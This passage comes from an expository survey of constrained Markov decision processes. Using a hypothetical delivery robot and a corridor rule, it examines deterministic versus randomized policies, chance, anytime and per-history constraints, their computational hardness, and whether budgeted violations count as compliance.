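The design is similar, but the agent now tracks an allowance b for each cost instead of a demand for reward. Each time it acts, it subtracts the action's cost from the allowance and divides the rest among the possible next states. The algorithm rounds these allowances up, so every policy that stays within the budgets remains available, along with some that slightly exceed them.

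The running time grows exponentially with the number of budgets m. If costs are at most 1, it is at most proportional to

H⁶ᵐ⁺¹ S⁴ᵐ⁺² A / ε³ᵐ.

In the example with 10 steps, 100 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10²² for one budget and 2 × 10³⁹ for two. McMahan also tried the algorithm on knapsack problems, where it ran faster than a textbook approximation method and almost always stayed within the budget anyway.

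Unlike the 2024 version, the algorithm can handle chance constraints on accumulating costs, such as "total damage exceeds 5 on at most 1% of runs". These are hard even when randomized policies are allowed, because whether an action is acceptable depends on all the damage so far. The algorithm adds the rounded damage total to the state, and the constraint loosens slightly to "total damage exceeds 5 + ε on at most 1% + ε of runs". A rule whose cost is counted only once per run does not need this.

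If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best deterministic policy, even with one budget, or always find a deterministic policy that keeps to two budgets without overspending. Allowing some overspending does not always make the problem tractable. McMahan shows that if the number of constraints grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, finding a deterministic policy within ε of all the budgets is NP-hard for any ε.

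The subset-sum example shows how a polynomial-time algorithm can exist alongside these results. With a target of 15, choosing g₁ in the states for 5 and 9 gives probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 instead of 0.60 and 0.40. An algorithm that may overspend by ε can accept this policy, even though the subset-sum problem has no solution, unless ε is below 1/25. With 20-digit numbers, ε would have to be around 10⁻²⁰, and a running time that grows as 1/ε⁶ would be far too long to be practical.

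### An overspend on a rule

Exceeding a fuel budget by 1% may not matter, but exceeding a budget for rule violations means that the agent breaks the rule on more runs than the budget allows. With a budget of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm can return a policy under which a robot breaks the rule on 6% of runs. Someone who defines compliance as staying within the budget would have to say that this robot does not comply.

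For a single rule, the 2024 algorithm is therefore the better choice, because it gives up reward rather than exceeding the budget. For several rules, the engineer can run the 2025 algorithm with budgets reduced by ε, so that a policy that slightly exceeds them still meets the original ones. The delivery robot would lose no reward, since its best deterministic policy is the same at a budget of 0.04 as at 0.05. But in other problems, no policy may meet the reduced budgets. In the subset-sum example with a target of 14, the only policy that works uses both budgets completely, so reducing either one makes the problem unsolvable.

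If every budget is zero, the problem can be solved exactly. The engineer can delete every action that risks breaking a rule, then every action that risks reaching a state with no actions left, and repeat until nothing more needs deleting. What remains is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. This works for any number of safety rules, as long as the automata that track them don't make the model too large. The hardness therefore comes from letting an agent break the rules a certain amount while requiring it to decide where to do so without randomizing, rather than from the rules themselves.

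### Learning deterministic policies under chance constraints

These algorithms all require the transition probabilities as input. An agent that has to learn them from data needs samples as well as computing time.

In 2025, Yi, Lu and Wu, in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a method for finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on the probability that discounted total cost exceeds a threshold. It has three stages:

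1. Sample every action in every state many times to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Simulate every deterministic policy in the estimated model and count how often its total cost stays below the threshold.
3. Discard the policies that fail too often, and return the one with the highest reward among the rest.

The second stage makes the method practical only for small problems. With two actions per state, a problem with 10 states has 1,024 stationary deterministic policies, and one with 60 states has more than 10¹⁸.

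The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest distance between any policy's probability of success and the required probability. The delivery robot's policies have violation probabilities of 0, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and higher, so Δ is 0.01 when the limit is 0.05. Lowering the limit to 0.045 halves Δ and quadruples the bound. At a limit of exactly 0.04, Δ is zero and the bound is infinite, even though this is one of the few limits at which the robot loses nothing by using a deterministic policy.

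Lu and Yi's 2026 method needs far fewer samples because its bound covers all policies in the class at once. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, not its square, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The method uses a fixed safety margin in place of Δ and returns "unresolved" if no policy passes with that margin. However, the solver it relies on may still have to do the exponential search.

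Montenegro and colleagues adjust a policy gradually instead of comparing complete policies. Their guarantees for switching off the noise assume that the reward and cost of a deterministic policy change smoothly with its parameters. A robot that must either enter or wait on each type of run doesn't meet this condition, because changing one choice makes its reward and cost jump.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, also work with continuous states and controls. They require a system to stay in a safe region forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Their model tracks violations as the corridor automaton does, and also stores the current discount factor γᵗ because they discount performance but not violations. They repeatedly adjust a penalty for violations and solve the resulting unconstrained problem,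 and report that this converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and satisfies the safety requirement.

Such a result cannot hold for every finite model, because no deterministic policy for the delivery robot reaches the lowest upper bound that a fine can give.

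## The view that the limit must hold on every run or after every history

With a budget of 0.05, the delivery robot enters on every urgent run, whether or not its designer lets it flip coins. Under the two views discussed so far, the limit applies to the probability of a violation before anyone knows the type of run. That probability is 5%, but it rises to 100% once an urgent run begins. Some researchers therefore want the limit to hold on every run, or at least after every reachable history.

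### Haviv's example

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) uses an example to show that a limit on an average can make an agent act oddly partway through a run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the example in full.

An agent starts in state x and moves to either chain 1 or state y, each with probability 1/2. In y it chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. A chain is a group of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and each chain contains some bad states.

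| Chain | How the agent gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance | 0.20 | $0 |
| 2 | action a in y | 0.05 | $10 |
| 3 | action b in y | 0.10 | $20 |

The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125. For an agent that plans from x, action a gives

1/2 × 0.20 + 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.125,

and action b gives 0.15. The agent must always choose a, because a already uses the whole limit and any chance of b would exceed it. But an agent that started in y would choose b, which doubles the reward and keeps the share at 0.10.

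In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it is why dynamic programming can solve a problem backwards. But in Haviv's example, the agent in y gives up half its reward to make up for the bad states in chain 1, even though it already knows it will never enter that chain.

*On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) restates the example in a form closer to the corridor rule. The agent tries to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and the three shares become probabilities of hitting an unsafe state.

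Chong and colleagues reply to Haviv that the policy is still optimal in y, but under a different limit. Chain 1 uses up 1/2 × 0.20 = 0.10 of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025. The agent reaches y on only half of all runs, so it can afford a share of 0.025 / (1/2) = 0.05 there, and only action a achieves that. In general,

limit in y = (overall limit − contribution of the runs that miss y) / P(reaching y).

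A policy that satisfies the usual optimality conditions from the start is provably also optimal in every state it reaches, under that state's adjusted limit.

For the delivery robot, the formula gives a limit of (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 100% on urgent runs, 1/6 on busy runs and 0 on ordinary runs. The robot enters with exactly these probabilities, so the adjusted limits describe its policy correctly but give nobody grounds to object to it.

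### A limit that loosens with luck

The adjusted limit in Haviv's example is stricter than the original one. It can also be looser, which is more worrying, and Chong and colleagues show this with a lottery. Someone wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. After losing the lottery, this person can buy a yacht and be broke 40% of the time, or not buy one and be broke 20% of the time. If the plan is never to buy the yacht after losing, and the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is

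(0.30 − 0.99 × 0.20) / 0.01 = 10.2.

A share of time cannot exceed 1, so this limit has no effect, and the optimal policy is to squander the winnings. This is because a win is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards barely affects the average, not because a winner can afford more.

Misra and colleagues object that a safety guarantee should not change with previous outcomes. This seems right for the corridor rule, because the rarity of urgent runs does not protect a worker who meets the robot on one.

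Their own repair is less convincing. It gives every state a separate fine for exceeding the same limit of 0.125, which leads the agent in y to choose b. But by their figures, b gives 0.15 from the start, so the policy breaks the limit there.

Chong and colleagues reach the same action more openly. They suggest limiting only what a decision can affect. The agent's actions in y don't affect whether it lands in chain 1, so they would drop chain 1 and apply the limit separately to chains 2 and 3. Action b is then best from both x and y. The overall share rises to 0.15, of which 0.10 comes from chance and 0.05 from the agent's choice.

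Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which must hold with probability one instead of on average. This rules out squandering a lottery win. But no policy meets the constraint in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end in chain 1, where the share is 0.20 whatever the agent does. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* had compared the two kinds of constraint in 1989 and found them equivalent for some classes of problems but not for many others. A sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, covers problems with several separate chains, like Haviv's, and proves that if any policy meets the constraint, a nearly optimal stationary policy exists.

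The policies that a sample-path constraint permits depend on what counts as one path. If each delivery is a path, a 5% limit forbids the robot from ever entering. If a robot's whole working life is one long path of independent deliveries, a robot that enters on all urgent runs and one in six busy runs complies, because its long-run share of violations is 5% with probability one. An operator who permanently gives the bold policy to one robot in six does not comply, because the long-run share for each of those robots is 10%.

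### The same limit on every type of run

A limit after every history is easier to meet than a limit on every delivery. Suppose the engineer requires a violation probability of at most 5% once the type of run is known. The robot then does best to enter on 5% of runs of every type:

| Type of run | Probability of entering | Contribution to violation probability | Contribution to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
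| ordinary | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| busy | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| urgent | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| total | | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The gain falls from 1.3 to 0.27, while the overall violation probability stays at 5%. Someone who works in the corridor only during urgent runs now faces the same 5% chance of a violation as everyone else. The robot now has to randomize on every run. This agrees with the earlier bound of one extra action per budget, since there are now three binding limits and the robot randomizes in three states. A robot that sees only the type of run and cannot randomize could never enter the corridor.

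This may not be an improvement. The robot breaks the rule as often as before, but it now gains an average of 5.4 per violation instead of 26, because 90% of the violations happen on ordinary runs. Someone who thinks only a pressing need can excuse a violation would prefer the original robot. Spreading the violations evenly makes more sense if the limit is a promise to each person who might be in the corridor.

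A history also contains more than the type of run. Take the variation in which the robot stands at the entrance and the alarm stops with probability 1/2 after each wait. One deterministic policy was to wait five times and enter only if the alarm was still sounding. Its violation probability is about 3.1% at the start, but 6.25% after one wait and 100% after five, so a 5% limit after every history excludes it. A robot that enters with probability 1/39 at every step passes, because its probability v of ever entering during the alarm satisfies

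v = 1/39 + 38/39 × 1/2 × v, so v = 1/20,

however often it has already waited.

A robot that decides by the clock fails for the same reason as the robot that counts. Once the clock shows a second at which the robot enters, it is certain to violate the limit. A robot that rolls a die at the moment of acting passes, because no history contains the result before the robot acts on it. This kind of limit therefore favors the unpredictable robot over the predictable one, while a ban on randomization does the opposite.

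### Limits under which a coin gains nothing

The 5% limit in these examples covers only future violations, so the robot's entry no longer counts once it has happened. If the limit also covers past violations, it applies again after the coin has landed, and randomizing no longer helps.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies the simplest limit of this sort, an anytime constraint, which requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. The paper's example is a car, which needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average. The total must be checked at every step because some costs can be negative. Refueling, for example, lowers the total, but the car must not run out of fuel before it reaches the filling station.

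They prove that randomization never helps here, by turning any randomized policy that meets the constraint into a deterministic one that does at least as well:

1. After each history, list the actions that the randomized policy takes with positive probability.
2. Always take the one with the highest expected reward from there on.

The new policy can reach only histories that the old one could reach, and none of those exceeded the budget. Its reward is at least as high, because the best of several values is never below their average. The same replacement fails under a limit on the average, because the delivery robot would then enter on every busy run and exceed its budget.

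*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to agents that cannot see the state directly. Such an agent maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. In the paper's example, a rover must choose between two tunnels. Driving over rocks damages its wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected cost may be at most 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, while tunnel B is known to be clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

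If the sensor reports rocks, the believed probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The opposite report lowers the expected cost to 2, and the two cases average 5. Under an ordinary budget, the best policy is to enter the tunnel even after a report of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They note that banning randomization would not prevent it, because the policy is already deterministic.

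Their remedy is to require, after every history,

expected cost of the actions taken so far + expected future cost ≤ limit,

with each past action charged at the cost the agent expected when it acted. Some deterministic policy is then always optimal, provided that any policy meets the limits. If a randomized policy meets the limit after each result of its coin flip, then each of the actions it might take is acceptable alone, and the agent can simply take the best one.

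Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, give perhaps the clearest explanation. They study agents that do not know the exact transition probabilities and must meet a threshold under the worst ones in a given set. Suppose an agent randomizes between a safe action and an unsafe one so that the average just meets the threshold. If the unsafe action is chosen, the agent reaches a history from which it can no longer guarantee the threshold, so randomizing has only delayed the violation by one step. Every action the agent might take must therefore be safe by itself, and the agent has no reason to randomize between a better safe action and a worse one.

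Under any of these three constraints, a limit of 0.05 means the delivery robot never enters, since a single entry counts as 1. The constraints differ when the robot is unsure whether the alarm is on. Suppose it has a poor microphone and is 97% confident that the alarm is off. Ho and colleagues would count an entry as 0.03, so the robot may enter once, but a second such entry in the same run would exceed the limit. An anytime constraint with the same limit forbids even the first entry, because the robot might be wrong.

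### Subprocess-constrained MDPs

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) work out the general theory of limits that cover only future costs. They give each state s its own limit θ(s) and require that

expected discounted future cost after history h ≤ θ(current state)

for every history h that the agent can reach. The 5% limit on each type of run is a special case, apart from the discounting.

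Discounting does less harm here than under a single overall budget. A robot can no longer satisfy the limit by waiting 300 steps to enter, because the limit applies again at step 300, where entering has a cost of 1. Entering with a small probability at every step, as in the example from Savas and colleagues, still satisfies the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a probability of about 0.0005, the expected discounted cost is 0.05 however long the robot has already waited.

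When the limit must hold after every history, an agent can earn more by remembering more than its current state, which never helps under an ordinary budget with one discount factor. Gan and Mandal show this with a small example. An agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ in either case. In s₃, action a has reward 0 and cost 0, while action b has reward 1 and cost 1. The limits are θ(s₁) = 0 and θ(s₂) = θ(s₃) = 1. A stationary policy that takes b in s₃ with any positive probability breaks the limit in s₁, so it must always take a and earns 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take b after s₂ and a after s₁, which earns γ/2.

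Finding the best stationary policy is also NP-hard, and it remains so if the engineer accepts a small enough loss of reward and small enough violations of the limits. The proof turns a logical formula into a decision problem. The formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The agent starts at a random clause, picks one of its three terms and moves to the state for that variable, where it chooses between an action that earns and costs 1 and an action that earns and costs nothing. Gan and Mandal set the rewards and limits so that:

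- after picking "p", the agent has already been paid and must choose the free action;
- after picking "not p", it is paid only if it chooses the action that costs 1.

A stationary policy must act the same way in p's state whichever term led there, so it in effect assigns true or false to every variable. It earns the full reward only if that assignment satisfies every clause. An agent with memory can treat p as true on one run and false on the next, and it earns the full reward whether or not the formula has a solution.

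This is why allowing memory makes the problem easier. The algorithm, value-set iteration, stores a set of pairs (expected reward, expected cost) for each state, instead of a single value:

1. Start every state with a square large enough to contain all possible pairs.
2. In each state, keep the pairs that the agent can produce by choosing probabilities for its next action and a pair from the set of each possible next state. Discard those whose cost exceeds θ(s).
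3. Repeat until the sets stop shrinking.

For the delivery robot without discounting, the set for an urgent run is the line of pairs (30p, p), where p is the probability of entering and is at most 0.05. This line ends at (1.5, 0.05), and the lines for busy and ordinary runs end at (0.5, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.05). The average of the three endpoints, weighted by how often each type of run occurs, is (0.27, 0.05), which is the same gain as before. If the limit applied only at the start, the line for urgent runs would continue to (30, 1), and the robot could again gain 1.3.

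To act, the agent only needs to remember the two numbers in its current target pair, however long the run. At each step, it splits that pair into action probabilities and a new target pair for each possible next state.

The exact sets can become too complicated to store, so Gan and Mandal round them to a grid with spacing (1 − γ) × min(ε, δ/2). The resulting policy's reward is within ε of the best possible, and it exceeds no limit by more than δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it can still be very long. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the grid has about 1.6 × 10¹³ points per state. Their implementation searches only for the corners of each set, and on a problem with 4 states and 5 actions it finished after 37 rounds.

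### What the stricter limits cost

The delivery robot loses about four-fifths of its gain under a 5% limit on each type of run, and all of it if past violations count. The loss is smaller in other problems. Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that plans under an ordinary budget, using the rover example and several benchmarks, including three sizes of RockSample, in which a rover collects rocks.

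| Problem | Reward, ordinary budget | Runs over the limit | Reward, limit after every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| rover example | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| larger tunnel problem | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

No run went over the limit in the last column. Some of the lost reward may be due to the algorithm rather than the limits. When Ho and colleagues made the limits too loose to matter, the algorithm reached only 14.9 on the medium RockSample problem in five minutes, while a standard algorithm for unconstrained problems reached 23.9.

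A simpler fix is to keep the ordinary budget and have the agent replan at every step with what remains of it. In the rover example this eliminated the violations, but the reward was only 6.12, compared with 10.00 for a policy that accounted for the later limits from the beginning.

Ganguly and Ghosh give an example in which the best policy that meets the threshold on every possible run earns a reward of 0, while one that meets it only in expectation earns 1/2. They use the stricter requirement as a benchmark for reward, but their algorithm enforces only the expectation requirement and may randomize.

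An agent under an anytime constraint also needs to remember how much cost it has incurred. McMahan and Zhu describe a two-step problem in which the first step costs either nothing or the whole budget, with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward x for an action that costs the whole budget. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the action whenever that cost was zero, so it earns x/2 on average. Without that memory, it can never take the action, because doing so might exceed the budget, and it earns nothing. For the corridor rule, the automaton already supplies this memory.

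Under an ordinary budget, a randomized policy is easy to compute, while a deterministic one is hard. Allowing randomization does not make the problem easier under an anytime constraint, because randomized policies do no better than deterministic ones. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because any knapsack problem can be written in this form. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard, by an argument similar to the earlier one from the subset-sum problem.

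The best reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only profitable action uses the whole budget, any cut in the budget reduces the reward to zero.

These results matter mostly for costs with many digits, such as fuel. If costs need only a few digits and the number of budgets is fixed, McMahan and Zhu's method adds the running total to the state and solves the problem in polynomial time. Their exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem with random costs. A version that may overspend by 10%, similar to McMahan's later approximation algorithms, handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds.

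Allowing policies to randomize can even make a problem harder. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais and Busatto-Gaston, 2022) considers specifications in which a probabilistic requirement about the next few steps must hold throughout a run. An algorithm can always determine whether some deterministic policy meets such a specification, but no algorithm can determine this in every case when policies may randomize.

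The last difficulty is that chance alone may break the limit. Suppose that 1% of runs begin with the robot on a patch of ice, from which it slides into the corridor 30% of the time whatever it does. An overall limit of 5% is easy to meet, but no policy can meet a 5% limit after every history. Ganguly and Ghosh face a severe form of this problem. Under one common description of uncertainty about transition probabilities, the worst case can move the agent to any state, including states the original model never visits. If one of those states is bad enough, no policy meets the limit and their guarantee on reward becomes empty.

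Whether a policy meets the limit can also depend on where the engineer assigns the cost in the model. Under the limit in Ho and colleagues, if the model assigns the cost to the action that risks a slide into the corridor, a 2% risk has a cost of 0.02, which is below a limit of 0.05. If the model instead assigns a cost of 1 when the robot observes that it has arrived in the corridor, the same slide breaks that limit.

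The state-by-state limits of Gan and Mandal suggest a solution. An engineer can set θ(s) to the unavoidable violation probability from state s plus a fixed allowance. On the ice, the limit would be 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. This follows the advice of Chong and colleagues to limit only what a decision can affect. It also doesn't encourage the robot to drive onto ice, because the limit in each earlier state includes the risk of everything that follows.

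## The view that a planned violation breaks the rule whatever its probability

If the limit is the unavoidable violation probability plus an allowance, the robot can still use the allowance to enter the corridor deliberately. On the strictest view of compliance, the allowance must be zero. A robot that enters the corridor because doing so increases its reward has broken the rule, whether it does so on every run or on one run in a million. This view treats skids differently, since the robot doesn't enter on purpose.

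### Prices and sanctions

Apart from the coin flip on busy runs, the robot with a budget of 0.05 behaves as if it had to pay a toll of 10, the price of violation, to use the corridor during alarms. The best argument for the strict view is that an agent that treats a prohibition as a toll has not followed it.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which is money charged for doing what is permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. Economists tend to see the law as a list of official prices. Cooter thinks they overlook that some misbehavior should be forbidden even to people willing to pay for it.

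According to Cooter, the two also affect behavior differently. A sanction creates a jump in cost at the line between permitted and forbidden acts, usually more than enough to deter most people. Few people are close to indifferent, so a moderately larger penalty changes behavior little, while moving the line changes it a lot. With a price, many people are deciding whether to do slightly more or slightly less, so small changes in the price affect their behavior.

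By this test the robot faces a price, since its violation probability drops from 10% to 4% as the fine passes 10. A fine of 40 would work like a sanction. The robot would never enter, and raising the fine to 50 would change nothing, but extending the rule to the lobby would keep the robot out of the lobby too. So the same formula can describe a price or a sanction, depending on how the fine compares with the gains from violating the rule.

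Cooter also uses state of mind to tell prices from sanctions. A price usually depends on the harm done, not the person's state of mind, while a sanction is usually heavier for intentional harm. In the constrained MDP, a violation counts as 1 whether the robot skidded into the corridor or drove in deliberately.

Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure an activity's harm but don't know the right amount of the activity, and sanctions when they know the right amount but can't measure the harm. When a rule forbids an activity entirely, the right amount is none. The figure of 10 doesn't measure harm, because it would be 30 with a budget of 0.03, even though each entry would put the people in the corridor in the same danger.

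Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, rejects the argument that the distinction between prices and penalties has no practical content since both attach costs to actions. Migotti grants, however, that some penalties can easily be made to look just like prices. The argument is more tempting for a constrained MDP than for a legal code, because the model attaches only a cost to a violation. But an engineer can still express a prohibition by deleting the action or setting the budget to zero.

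If somebody with authority over the rule chose the 5%, "price" is the right word for what the robot incurs, but the rule is no longer "never enter the corridor while the alarm sounds".

### Day-care centers that fined late parents

A field experiment suggests that people notice the difference. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centers closed at 16:00, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. From week 5, six randomly chosen centers fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The fine did not grow with the delay. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

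The averages below come from their figures for each center:

| Late pickups per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. The fine may have led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy, rather than a kindness they should not exploit. Alternatively, it may have shown parents how mild the penalty for lateness was. The contract hadn't specified one, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their place, until the small fine suggested that nothing worse would follow.

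Only the first explanation supports the strict view. If the second is right, parents were already weighing the consequences of breaking the rule and learned that these were mild.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a follow-up with ten centers over 18 weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern and recorded which families were late. Lateness increased more among families that had already been late more often. This resembles the robot's behavior, because most of the violations came from those who presumably had the most use for them.

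Fines can also work as intended. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the explanation and how much to the larger penalties.

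The robot would never react to a fine as the Haifa parents did. A fine can only make it enter less often, because only cost held it back before. The experiment therefore supports the strict view by analogy at most. It suggests that "this is wrong" and "this costs 10 shekels" can be different reasons for a person, but a robot that maximizes reward within a budget acts only on the second kind.

### A plan with a condition attached

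A defender of the robot might say that on busy runs it plans to roll a die and enter only if the die comes up 1, and that this is not a plan to break the rule.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar defense in *Holloway v. United States* (1999). A federal carjacking statute applied to people who took a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to steal cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a hard time. The Court held that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough to meet the statute's intent requirement. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe discusses the general problem of conditional intent in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* (2004).

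Some conditions make a plan innocent. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for US states, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. "Enter if the alarm has stopped" falls under this exception, because the rule is about entering during an alarm. Entering is just as dangerous after a die comes up 1 as after any other number, so "Enter if the die comes up 1" does not qualify. Conditions based on the clock or the battery reading fail for the same reason.

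"Enter if the run is urgent" is a harder case. Urgency doesn't make the corridor safer, so this condition fails the test too, but it might justify an exception. A hospital could decide that its robot should cross during an alarm when it is carrying blood for an operation. The strict view is compatible with this exception as long as the hospital writes it into the rule. In the example, the rule has no such exception, and the robot enters on urgent runs because 30 is more than 10.

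The analogy is limited because Holloway was convicted for taking cars, not just for having a plan. On a busy run where the die comes up 4, the robot waits, and nobody has grounds to complain about that run. The strict view is best understood as a claim about policies. A policy that assigns a probability of 1/6 to entering doesn't comply, even if the robot waits on every busy run of its first month.

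### What norm-following agents count as compliance

Some researchers design agents to take account of norms, which are rules of conduct such as laws, duties and social conventions. Whether an agent that plans a small violation still counts as complying depends on how they build the norms into the agent.

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), De Giacomo and colleagues attach a separate device, the "bolt," to a learning agent. The bolt has its own sensors and gives the agent extra reward when its behavior satisfies certain temporal-logic formulas. The agent then maximizes the sum of its own reward and the bolt's. If the bolt gave a reward of 10 for every run that kept the corridor rule, the delivery robot would behave as it does under a fine of 10. With a reward of 40, it would never enter the corridor. Conformity is therefore a matter of degree, and the design allows a planned violation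 when the agent gains more from it than it loses in reward from the bolt.

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) instead defines a moral principle as a test that a policy passes or fails, and looks for the best policy that passes. The framework allows different tests. One, modeled on divine command theory, rejects any policy that could lead into a forbidden state. Another, modeled on prima facie duties, accepts a policy if the expected total penalty for neglected duties is within a tolerance. The delivery robot fails the first test but can pass the second, which has the same form as a budget.

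*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) considers an agent that sometimes cannot obey all its norms. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight. At every step the agent either keeps a norm or suspends it, and each step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted over time. The agent chooses a policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

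They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people who are talking (5), don't get damaged (200) and don't let people get injured (40,000). When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, compared with 200 for damage. When it finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone, it vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage. Ignoring the glass for even one step would carry an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, because a person has a 12.5% chance of walking in.

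These are planned violations, but the robot commits them only to avoid worse ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent pursue reward only among the actions that best satisfy the norms. With the corridor rule as its only norm, the delivery robot would therefore always wait, however much reward it gave up. Of these approaches, theirs is the closest to the strict view.

This protection depends on what the engineer calls a norm, however, because a task written as a norm can outweigh a rule, just as reward can under a tariff. The vacuum robot's norm "Keep the rooms clean", for example, is really its job. Suppose the delivery robot had a norm against being late, with a weight of 1 per step, and the corridor rule had a weight of 20. If crossing took one step and ended the delay, the robot would wait through an alarm of 10 steps, because the discounted weight of the lateness would be about 9.6, but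 it would enter during an alarm of 30 steps, because the lateness from waiting would weigh about 26.

Discounting also affects the verdicts. In the last test, the robot can warn a person about the glass, perhaps interrupting a phone call, and then leave the glass on the floor forever. The penalty for this plan is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96, which is less than the 200 for vacuuming up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, the same plan would have a penalty of about 204, and vacuuming would have the lower penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

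| Approach | A policy complies if | Does a robot that enters on 5% of runs for reward comply? |
|---|---|---|
| restraining bolt | no fixed test; more conformity earns more | partly |
| forbidden states | it can never reach one | no |
| duties with a tolerance | expected penalties stay within the tolerance | yes, if the tolerance is large enough |
| least violation | no other policy has a lower violation cost | no, if waiting breaks no norm |

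### Risks that add up

The actions discussed so far are certain to break the rule. Most actions only risk breaking it, and the strict view is harder to defend for them.

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* for moral theories that prohibit some kind of action whatever the consequences. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, but nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. The question is how sure we must be that the skier isn't innocent before we may shoot.

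The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. The strict view is such a theory, because no amount of reward can justify a violation. If an action has a probability p of being forbidden, a theory of this kind has three options:

- It can forbid the action whenever p is above 0. Nearly every action carries some tiny risk, so this forbids nearly everything.
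- It can forbid the action only when p is 1. Almost nothing is completely certain, so the prohibition almost never applies.
- It can forbid the action when p is above some threshold t. Then two actions may each be permissible whatever happens with the other, while doing both is forbidden.

The delivery robot illustrates all three if its microphone is unreliable. A ban on all risk keeps it out of the corridor permanently, since no microphone is perfect. A ban only on violations that are certain lets it enter even when it is 99.9% confident that the alarm is on. A threshold of 5% lets it enter when it is 96% confident that the alarm is off, and lets it do the same on a later run. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the two entries breaks the rule is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%, which is above the threshold.

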